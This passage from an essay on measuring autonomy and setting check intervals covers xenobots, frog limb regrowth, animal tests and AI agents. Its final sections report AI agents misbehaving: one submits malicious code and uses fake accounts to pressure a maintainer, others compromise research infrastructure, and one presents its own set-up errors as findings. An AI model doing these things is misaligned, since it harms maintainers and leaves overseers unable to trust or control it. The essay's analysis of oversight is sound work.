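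Without prompting, the xenobots' muscle cells fell into a common rhythm, which helped the xenobots move. The simulation had treated the timing of these cells as random noise. The xenobots also closed their own cuts unprompted.

Later xenobots needed even less construction. They swim with cilia, tiny beating hairs that grow through normal tissue development without gene editing, according to *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (2021). *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes how about 3,000 cells taken from a frog embryo stick together in a ball and grow cilia after three days. The ball then swims for 10 to 14 days, until its cells run out of stored energy. The researchers had to separate the cells and keep them in suitable fluid, but didn't have to shape the body or install the cilia.

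The same paper reports that xenobots can make copies of themselves. The researchers put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new xenobots within five days. No new xenobots formed in dishes that contained only loose cells, so the swimming was necessary.

This copying still takes a lot of supervision. Each round lasts a week, and someone has to change the fluid regularly to limit contamination and move the offspring to a new dish with fresh cells. The copying stopped after one round in four of five trials and after two rounds in the fifth. C-shaped xenobots, a shape found by computer search, gather bigger piles. Trials that started with them averaged three rounds over three trials, although a fungus cut one short. Their offspring were ordinary balls, so the improved shape was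 not passed on.

### What the xenobots' makers disagree about

The scientists who developed xenobots draw different conclusions from this work. Levin writes that the researchers added nothing to the cells and only freed them from the influence of the rest of the embryo. In his view, these skin cells form a moving "proto-organism" that can copy itself by default. Blackiston says the data do not support press claims that xenobots have cognition or invented new behaviour by themselves. He points out that biologists have known for decades that tissue with cilia can swim. He adds that the copying is fragile and requires the investigator to adjust several conditions carefully. He does not consider xenobots organisms by any definition and has taken his name off several articles that misrepresented the findings.

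Kriegman wrote in 2023 that xenobots were not yet useful because "they cannot solve any problems at all", and that biological robots might never become a viable technology. He calls xenobots autonomous, but in the sense that they maintain their structure without human help.

Much of this disagreement disappears once a designer specifies the job. The cells can be left to assemble a body, grow cilia and close wounds, but the finished body has not been shown to find or avoid anything, or to complete a task. Capable material can produce a machine with very little capacity of its own, so the material and the machine need separate profiles.

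### Regrowing a frog's leg

A stronger case for handing work over to cells comes from an experiment by Nirosha Murugan and colleagues, including Levin. According to Science News' *A new device helps frogs regrow working legs after an amputation*, they amputated a hind leg from each of 115 adult frogs, which can't normally regrow one. For 24 hours, about a third wore a silicone cap over the wound, and another third wore the cap with a gel containing five drugs. The rest got no treatment. Over the next 18 months, untreated frogs grew useless spikes, while frogs given the drugs grew legs they could use to kick, stand and push off the walls of their tanks.

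The researchers did not specify where the frog's cells should put bone, nerves or blood vessels. In *Achieving a milestone, scientists regrow frog’s lost leg*, Silver quotes Levin describing the strategy as triggering dormant programs rather than "micromanaging complex growth".

The researchers still had to find a signal that worked. An earlier treatment with progesterone alone also made the limb grow, but only into a spike. Even the five-drug treatment did not give full control over the result. Silver reports dramatic growth in "many" of the treated frogs, which implies not all of them, and the new toes had no bone inside. The cap by itself also promoted some regrowth, so the drugs did not cause all of it.

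This loss of control over details may be typical of capable materials. Levin (2023) argues in *Darwin's agential materials* that self-correcting parts are easier to control through their goals but harder to control in detail, because they resist interference and sometimes behave unpredictably. A designer who needs a working leg might accept this, but one who needs a toe bone of an exact length would have to do much more of the work themselves.

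### From capacity to reliability

A single success can show that a system has a capacity, but a designer who wants to leave it unsupervised needs to know how often it succeeds. Small experiments give little information about this. All six cuttlefish in the waiting test waited for the shrimp, but if only 61 per cent of cuttlefish could wait, a sample of six would still all pass about one time in 20. To rule out a success rate below 99 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need 299 successes in a row.

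Getting each step right 99 per cent of the time is not enough for a long job. Suppose a robot lays a row of 100 tiles with this success rate for each tile. One crooked tile throws off all the tiles after it, so the row is right only if every tile is. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose someone checks the row after every ten tiles, and the robot lifts and lays again any block of ten that contains an error. A block is right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, so it takes 1/0.904, or about 1.11, attempts on average. The robot lays about 111 tiles on average to finish the row of 100, compared with 273 if the only check comes at the end.

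More frequent checks save tiles but take up the checker's time. If each check takes as long as laying one tile, these are the average costs:

| Tiles between checks | Chance that a block is right | Blocks laid | Tiles laid | Tiles plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 101 | 101 | 202 |
| 5 | 95% | 21.0 | 105 | 126 |
| 10 | 90% | 11.1 | 111 | 122 |
| 20 | 82% | 6.1 | 122 | 128 |
| 50 | 61% | 3.3 | 165 | 169 |
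| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 273 | 276 |

When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly √(c/q) steps, where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and q is the chance of an error at each step. Here the interval is √(1/0.01), or 10 steps. If the robot made only one error per thousand tiles, it would rise to about 31.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose instead that the robot misreads the floor plan on one job in a hundred and then gets every tile wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It still averages 99 per cent per tile, but 99 rows in 100 now come out right without any checks, and relaying a block in the remaining row never helps. A supervisor can watch for this by looking for repeated failures. If errors were independent, the same block of ten would fail three times in a row only about once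 in 1,100 tries, so three failures in a row are a good reason to stop the robot and look for a common cause.

Errors can also build up. Each generation of xenobots had fewer and smaller members than the one before, until the offspring were too small to move. An estimate of the chance of a fourth round based on the first round's success rate would have been far too high.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are reliable. If the checker misses one bad block in five, about 19 per cent of finished rows will contain an error, even though every block passed. Finally, the calculation assumes that the robot can redo a failed block without doing lasting damage.

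### Why more capacity can call for more oversight

A more capable system usually needs less help. But someone may need to check more often whether it is doing the right thing, because a system that remembers and waits can pursue a wrong goal for longer.

If the food on the grid is poisoned but smells the same, the gradient-follower gets stuck in the cup and never reaches it, so the trap that made it unreliable protects it. The agent with one stored bit goes round the wall and eats the poison after 16 steps. Its ability to get past obstacles makes it more useful when its goal is right, but also more dangerous when it isn't.

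Its goal is also harder to infer from its short-term behaviour. When the one-bit agent leaves the dead end, its first five steps take it away from the food, and an agent heading for something else in the north-west could take the same five steps. A supervisor who checks during these steps can't tell which agent it is, and one who assumes it is heading for something else and sends it back towards the food will return it to the dead end. The one-bit agent's behaviour begins to distinguish it from the other agent only at the sixth step, when it turns east.

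The frogs' legs posed a similar problem over a longer period. Murugan told Science News that the treated legs began to look slightly different at around four months. Someone who judged the treatment by the leg's shape after one month might have abandoned it. Within a few days, though, the researchers detected activity in molecular pathways that normally shape an embryo. This suggested that growth had started, but it couldn't show whether the toes would have bones.

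A check can also miss effects outside the place it examines. *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states* (Russell, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared frogs given the 24-hour treatment with frogs that had only lost a leg. In the treated frogs, the activity of 932 genes in the brain changed between one day and seven days after treatment, compared with 9 in the others. These counts are not a formal test of the difference, and most of the brain's response to amputation was similar in both groups. But a treatment applied only to the leg seems to have affected the brain, and inspecting the leg would not have revealed this.

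Systems that correct their own errors can hide faults even from someone who inspects the finished result. Levin describes this effect in evolution. If a mutation puts a frog embryo's mouth in the wrong place, the mouth can move to the right place during development, so natural selection is unlikely to remove the mutation. He suggests that this process has gone furthest in planarian flatworms, which have accumulated mutations over 400 million years but have no known mutant strains with abnormal bodies. By analogy, a supervisor who sees only finished work can't tell a sound system from one that is barely compensating for its faults. Recording how many corrections the system makes would help distinguish them.

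Capable parts also bring risks. Levin notes that today's robots, though he considers them brittle, are safe from anything like cancer, in which cells stop serving the body's goals. He adds that parasites can more easily hijack parts that respond to simple signals, much as slime from another culture misled the slime moulds in the Y-shaped maze.

Levin's evidence comes from embryos and evolution, so it doesn't establish how often capable machines need checking. Some improvements clearly allow less frequent checks, such as checks for crooked tiles when the tiling robot becomes more accurate. The case for more oversight is strongest when the system's goal is uncertain, its actions are hard to undo and its plans take a long time to show results.

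### Setting the interval between checks

These considerations can conflict, so the order in which a designer takes them matters. Limits on harm should come before savings in time. For the tiling robot, the decisions could go as follows:

1. **Find the steps that nobody can undo.** If the robot lays one tile a minute and the adhesive sets in 20 minutes, someone has to check each block well before the twentieth tile. An action that is irreversible immediately, such as cutting a pipe, needs a check beforehand.
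2. **Limit the harm from a wrong goal.** Suppose the robot might lay the wrong pattern, which would waste $5 per tile. If the owner can accept a loss of $40, the interval can't be longer than eight tiles.
3. **Find out when a check becomes informative.** If the right and wrong patterns have the same first six tiles, a check of the floor can't distinguish them until the seventh. The interval should therefore be seven or eight tiles. If the patterns differed only from the tenth tile, the designer would need another kind of check, such as reading the robot's stored plan, or would have to keep someone standing by.
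4. **Calculate the cheapest interval.** The reliability calculation gives ten tiles, which is over the limit of eight. Checking every eight tiles costs almost the same, about 122 tiles' worth of work in either case.
5. **Compare the interval with the tests.** If the robot has never laid more than five tiles in a row without help, the designer should start with five and add an inspection of its plan, since five tiles can't reveal the pattern.
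6. **Decide in advance what will change the interval.** A long run of successes under the same conditions is a reason to lengthen it, up to the limits on harm. A new floor, a new adhesive or a change to the robot's software is a reason to go back to the shorter interval and test again.

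## Assessing artificial agents

The tests for cells and animals also work on computer programs, with some changes. A program doesn't tire, and a tester can restart it from exactly the same state as often as necessary, which makes many controls easier. But its developers may have trained it on tasks very like the test, in which case a pass may show only that it learned the answer in training.

### Animal tests in a virtual arena

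The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena for testing programs on the kinds of tasks psychologists give to animals. An agent receives only the view in front of it and its own speed. Touching a green sphere, which stands for food, earns points and ends the trial. A yellow sphere earns points without ending the trial, and a red one ends it in failure. The score falls steadily with time. In 2019, the organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics competition gave developers the arena and the objects but kept the 300 test tasks secret, so nobody could train an agent on them.

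In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues compared 30 of the competing agents with 52 children aged six to ten, who played 40 of the tasks as an online game. Most of the agents had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at finding food in an open arena and at simple choices, but the children did better at everything else. Some of the variation among the children seems to come from experience with video games, so their scores partly measure skill at the controls.

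The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each earned about 49 per cent of the points. Their profiles were very different, as their percentile ranks among the children show:

| Group of tasks | ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Food in an open arena | 97th | 46th |
| Simple choices | 38th | 72nd |
| Fixed obstacles | 12th | 4th |
| Earlier tasks with changed colours | 1st | 18th |
| Earlier tasks with vision cut off at intervals | 62nd | 74th |
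| Objects that go out of sight | 25th | 0th |
| All 40 tasks | 22nd | 22nd |

Both agents were good at heading for food they could see. They beat the average child at three of the four open-arena tasks and in two simple Y-mazes. Both did worse than the average child at getting round a transparent barrier.

Trrrrr's results with a Y-shaped fence depended on where it started. It succeeded when it started outside the Y, facing the point where the arms meet, with the food inside. It did very poorly when it started inside the Y with the food at that point. Voudouris and colleagues treat the change of position as irrelevant to the task and suspect that the agents relied on shortcuts. But if the food was just behind the fence, the second layout is a trap like the cup on the grid. An agent outside the Y can get closer to the food for part of the way by sliding along an arm, but an agent inside must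 first move away from it. The average child succeeded in the first layout but scored only around the pass mark in the second.

Another comparison gives better evidence for shortcuts. Changing the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling significantly changed the agents' scores on a simple navigation task, although the colours were unrelated to the food's location.

In the waiting task, a green sphere fell off a ramp, followed by two yellow ones. An agent got the most points if it collected the yellow spheres before the green one ended the trial. Ironbar succeeded, while Trrrrr and the average child did poorly. In another waiting task, with vision cut off at intervals, Trrrrr succeeded and ironbar did not. Trrrrr also did well when it had to choose between a small reward close by and a large one across a floor that deducted points, while ironbar did poorly. Each agent had one score per task,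 so these results don't establish that either could reliably defer a reward.

The children's low score doesn't mean they were impatient, because a child who took the green sphere straight away may not have known that yellow ones were coming. Beran's conditions require the subject to know of both options. An agent could also pass by accident if it moved so slowly that the yellow spheres had fallen by the time it arrived. A tester could check for this by making the yellow spheres fall later. An agent that was waiting for them would then take the green sphere later too, while a slow agent would take it at the usual time.

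Success at a memory task can be just as ambiguous. Both agents did well in mazes with four or six arms leading out from a centre, but an agent can solve these without remembering every arm it has visited. If it takes the arms in clockwise order, it needs to know only which arm it has just left. A choice between several screens, with food hidden behind one, is harder to solve by a fixed rule, and in two such tasks the average child beat both agents.

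These agents date from 2019, before language models could act in such an arena. In 2024, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text (*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*). The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so neither comparison is good evidence of what current systems can do. The test designs are still useful, especially the secret tasks and the changes of colour and position.

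### Gradient-following in a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command (to open a file, for example), the program carries it out, and the model receives the result as more text.

Developers train these models by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes to the numbers inside the network, called weights, in the direction that reduces its errors. The training program follows a gradient, but the finished agent may or may not follow one in its own tasks. Similarly, a chess player can improve gradually without always taking the most valuable piece in reach.

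Suppose an agent has to make a piece of software run faster. It times the software, makes a small edit and keeps the edit only if the time falls. This is gradient-following, and it stops at a local optimum, where no small edit helps, even if a complete rewrite would be five times as fast.

The controls for bacteria can be adapted to this task. To mimic a uniform field, the tester reports the same time after every edit, and an agent that relies on the reported time will make no steady progress. To mimic a reversed gradient, the tester reports short times for slow versions and long times for fast ones, and such an agent will slow the software down. If the agent speeds the software up in either case, it is using what it learned in training about fast programs. If it points out that the times make no sense, the designer learns that it can notice faulty feedback, which is more useful to know than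 what the test was meant to show.

### Three places for a memory

A trace of the past can be in an agent's weights, in its context (the text that the model receives each time it runs) or in notes saved outside the model:

| Where the trace is | How long it usually lasts | How to test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until developers retrain the model | Use invented facts that were not in the training text |
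| Context | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Start a new session |
| Saved notes | Until someone changes or deletes them | Supply an empty notes folder |

Ordinary use doesn't change the weights of most models, so two copies with the same weights and context have the same probability of making each move, whatever they did before. Anything an agent has learned during use must therefore be in its context or its notes. To find out which, a tester can start one new session with the notes and another without them, as one would move a slime mould to a clean dish. Because a model's output is usually partly random, the tester needs to repeat each condition and compare how often the agent acts correctly.

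Long jobs can produce more text than the context can hold. One remedy is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. OpenAI says compaction improved how its programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, performs on long jobs.

A comparison using a later model, GPT-5.6, is close to a controlled test of memory. OpenAI reports that the model scored higher and worked more efficiently on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, after two changes of settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning and the other enabled compaction. Neither changes the weights, so the improvement came from what the model could carry forward from earlier in the game. A tester could measure each setting's effect by turning it on alone.

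Compaction can also lose information. If a detail has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A tester can measure the loss by, for example, telling the agent early on never to edit files in a certain folder, then giving it a reason to do so several summaries later.

If the agent then edits the file, the tester can check whether the latest summary still contains the instruction. If it doesn't, the instruction was lost in compaction. If it does, the agent received the instruction but failed to act on it. These faults need different repairs. In animals, it is much harder to tell whether a memory was lost or just not used.

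The T-mazes of Ni and colleagues suggest a further test. In a passive version, the agent reads at the start which of two databases to update, but has to finish a long series of other jobs before updating it. In an active version, the agent starts without this information and has to interrupt its work to open a file that contains it. An agent with a large context could pass the passive version and fail the active one, as Ni and colleagues' agents did in the mazes.

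### Where patience comes from

An agent may persist with a long job because its developers trained it with rewards only for finished work (or with a discount factor close to 1). It may also persist because of an instruction, such as a request not to submit anything until every check passes. Sometimes the surrounding program rejects early submissions, in which case the agent's persistence does not test the model's own patience.

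A tester can separate these causes by asking an agent to repair software that must pass ten checks. Suppose the agent has a version that passes six after five steps, and submitting it ends the job. With another 20 steps, the agent could produce a version that passes all ten. The tester runs the task with an instruction to be thorough, with an instruction to be quick, and with neither. If the agent continues only when told to be thorough, its patience depends on the instruction, as the grey parrot's did on the command "wait". A designer can then rely on that patience only where the instruction is present.

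The tester can also lengthen the remaining work until the agent submits the partial version half the time. This gives an indifference point measured in steps, as a rat's is measured in seconds. But the agent has to know how many steps it has. If the job might be cut off and score nothing, the agent may be right to submit early, like a rat that takes two pellets now because the four offered later may disappear.

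Asking a model whether it would prefer $10 today or $20 next month is a much weaker test. It will receive neither sum and doesn't have to wait, so its answer may only reflect what people have written about such choices. Even if the choice is sincere, the model may not stick to it. Beran's capuchins often chose the larger pile of food but then started eating too soon, and an agent may likewise propose a thorough plan but then submit its first draft.

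### First attempts at long tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on work its staff do, including planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

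A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings.

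An agent that relies on its first attempt may be failing to defer reward, taking an acceptable result now instead of working towards a better one. But even a patient agent would stop if it wrongly thought its draft was excellent, and Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A tester could separate the two explanations by telling the agent its draft's true score and the score of a good human answer. If the agent then keeps working and improves the draft, it had misjudged the draft. If it submits the draft anyway, with plenty of time left, impatience becomes more likely, though the agent may also not know how to do better.

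A misjudgement can spoil a long job. In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would not have known that anything was wrong with the set-up.

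Epoch's InnovationEval tests longer projects. Agents must discover a machine-learning technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents have never seen. In the first round, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

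AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that such work is still hard for the leading agents. It describes its findings as tentative and discusses how its team's known position in the debate might have influenced the research. The 15 per cent figure also comes from only one comparison technique, and could turn out to be unusually low or high when Epoch adds others.

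Agents are improving quickly at long jobs with a clearer brief. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. When it launched in October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

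### How much work agents finish alone

The most direct evidence on unsupervised work comes from records of people delegating real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks from the company's staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

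METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses such results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds on half its attempts. We can estimate one from OpenAI's figures if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks. In October, the agents had 0.85 successes per failure on the shorter tasks and 0.54 on the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.63. If this ratio also holds for shorter tasks, the odds reach 1, a 50% success rate, at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation gives about 50 minutes for March.

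The horizon is much shorter for a designer who needs more than an even chance of success. For an 80 per cent chance, it would be only about 16 minutes in October, though this is far outside the range of the data.

The success rate falls more slowly with length than it would if each hour carried the same independent risk of a fatal error. In that case, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 46 per cent would become 21 per cent, not 35. This may be because some kinds of task are much easier than others. Suppose agents succeed at 80 per cent of easy three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, for an average of 50 per cent. Doubling the length would reduce these rates to 64 and 4 per cent, which average 34 per cent, whereas squaring the original average would give 25 per cent. Agents may also correct some of their own errors, or researchers may choose more carefully which long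 tasks to delegate.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A single average would therefore mislead a designer about both kinds of work.

This spread also makes the trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If a company delegated only these two kinds of work, with success rates fixed at 79 per cent for monitoring and 25 per cent for the other, raising monitoring's share from a tenth to two fifths would lift the average success rate from 30 to 47 per cent without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain OpenAI's figures.

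Evaluators should report how much help an agent had alongside its success rate. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 tasks but needed help with 35 of those, they completed only 25 on their own.

In the same report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with unclear outcomes. Suppose 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 per cent.

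Companies also differ in what they measure. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may be biased because Hong found that models prefer their own output.

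Any of these figures may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure. To find an agent's limit, a tester needs tasks that it sometimes fails. As agents improve, these tasks take longer to build, and people take longer to complete them for comparison. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A profile of an AI agent should therefore include a date and the exact version tested.

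### When delegating an unreliable agent's work pays

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task themselves if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, the person spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours on average. Delegating saves time whenever the success rate is above one in six, the ratio of checking time to working time. This assumes that failed attempts do no damage and that the check always detects them.

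Checking agents' work can become the bottleneck. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day in October (5.7 eight-hour workdays). If each hour needed five minutes of checking, a researcher would spend nearly four hours a day on checking.

Errors may also spread from one piece of work to the next. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Someone who checked only whether the conclusions of the dependent manuscripts followed from their assumptions could have missed the error.

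When agents reach the required standard, people can stop doing the task. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The task is also a good one to hand over because a poor chart is easy to spot and replace.

### Levels of permitted autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role that their design leaves to the user, and applies the levels to a single request for research on the use of generative AI in the United States:

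- At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and works for long periods and asks for advice. The user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over directly.
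- At levels 4 and 5, the user is an approver and then only an observer.

The essay distinguishes an agent's autonomy from how much it can affect. An agent that can use only a calculator may process figures all day without supervision, so it has a lot of autonomy but can affect little. Another agent may have many tools but ask for feedback before using them.

One product can combine several levels. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and keep working on anything that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. The user is close to an observer for routine choices and an approver for important ones. A designer needs to know which decisions the agent treats as consequential, and a tester can find out by leaving questions unanswered and recording which decisions it waits on.

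The right level depends on both the success rate and the harm a failure could do. Suppose an agent that monitors training runs succeeds 79 per cent of the time, and each failure wastes $50,000 of computing. Another agent writes draft code and succeeds 25 per cent of the time, but a reviewer can throw out a bad draft in ten minutes. The first agent is more reliable, but a company has more reason to keep someone watching it.

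*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates. An independent body would issue them to developers to show other developers and other agents how an agent behaves. They could help people assess risks and build multi-agent systems. The essay argues for measuring autonomy separately from capability, including through tests in which a user works with the agent, because the usual benchmarks record only whether an agent completes a task.

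A certificate would have to describe an agent's settings, instructions and tools as well as its model. GPT-5.6 performed better on ARC-AGI-3 after a change to two memory settings, so a certificate based on tests with one pair of settings might not apply to the other. It also might not apply after a change to the instructions that make an agent wait or the tools that let it act on the outside world. If a developer changes any of these, someone should repeat the relevant tests before the certificate is renewed.

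An agent can score highly or be certified at a given level and still behave badly. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Evidence of greater ability can be a reason to reduce an agent's permissions. OpenAI's September report describes two such decisions. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it confined work with its Astra model to more secure environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, Astra-class models' share of computing in the affected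 research fell by a further 59 per cent. Most of that computing went to other models, so restricting one system did little to reduce the total amount of work.
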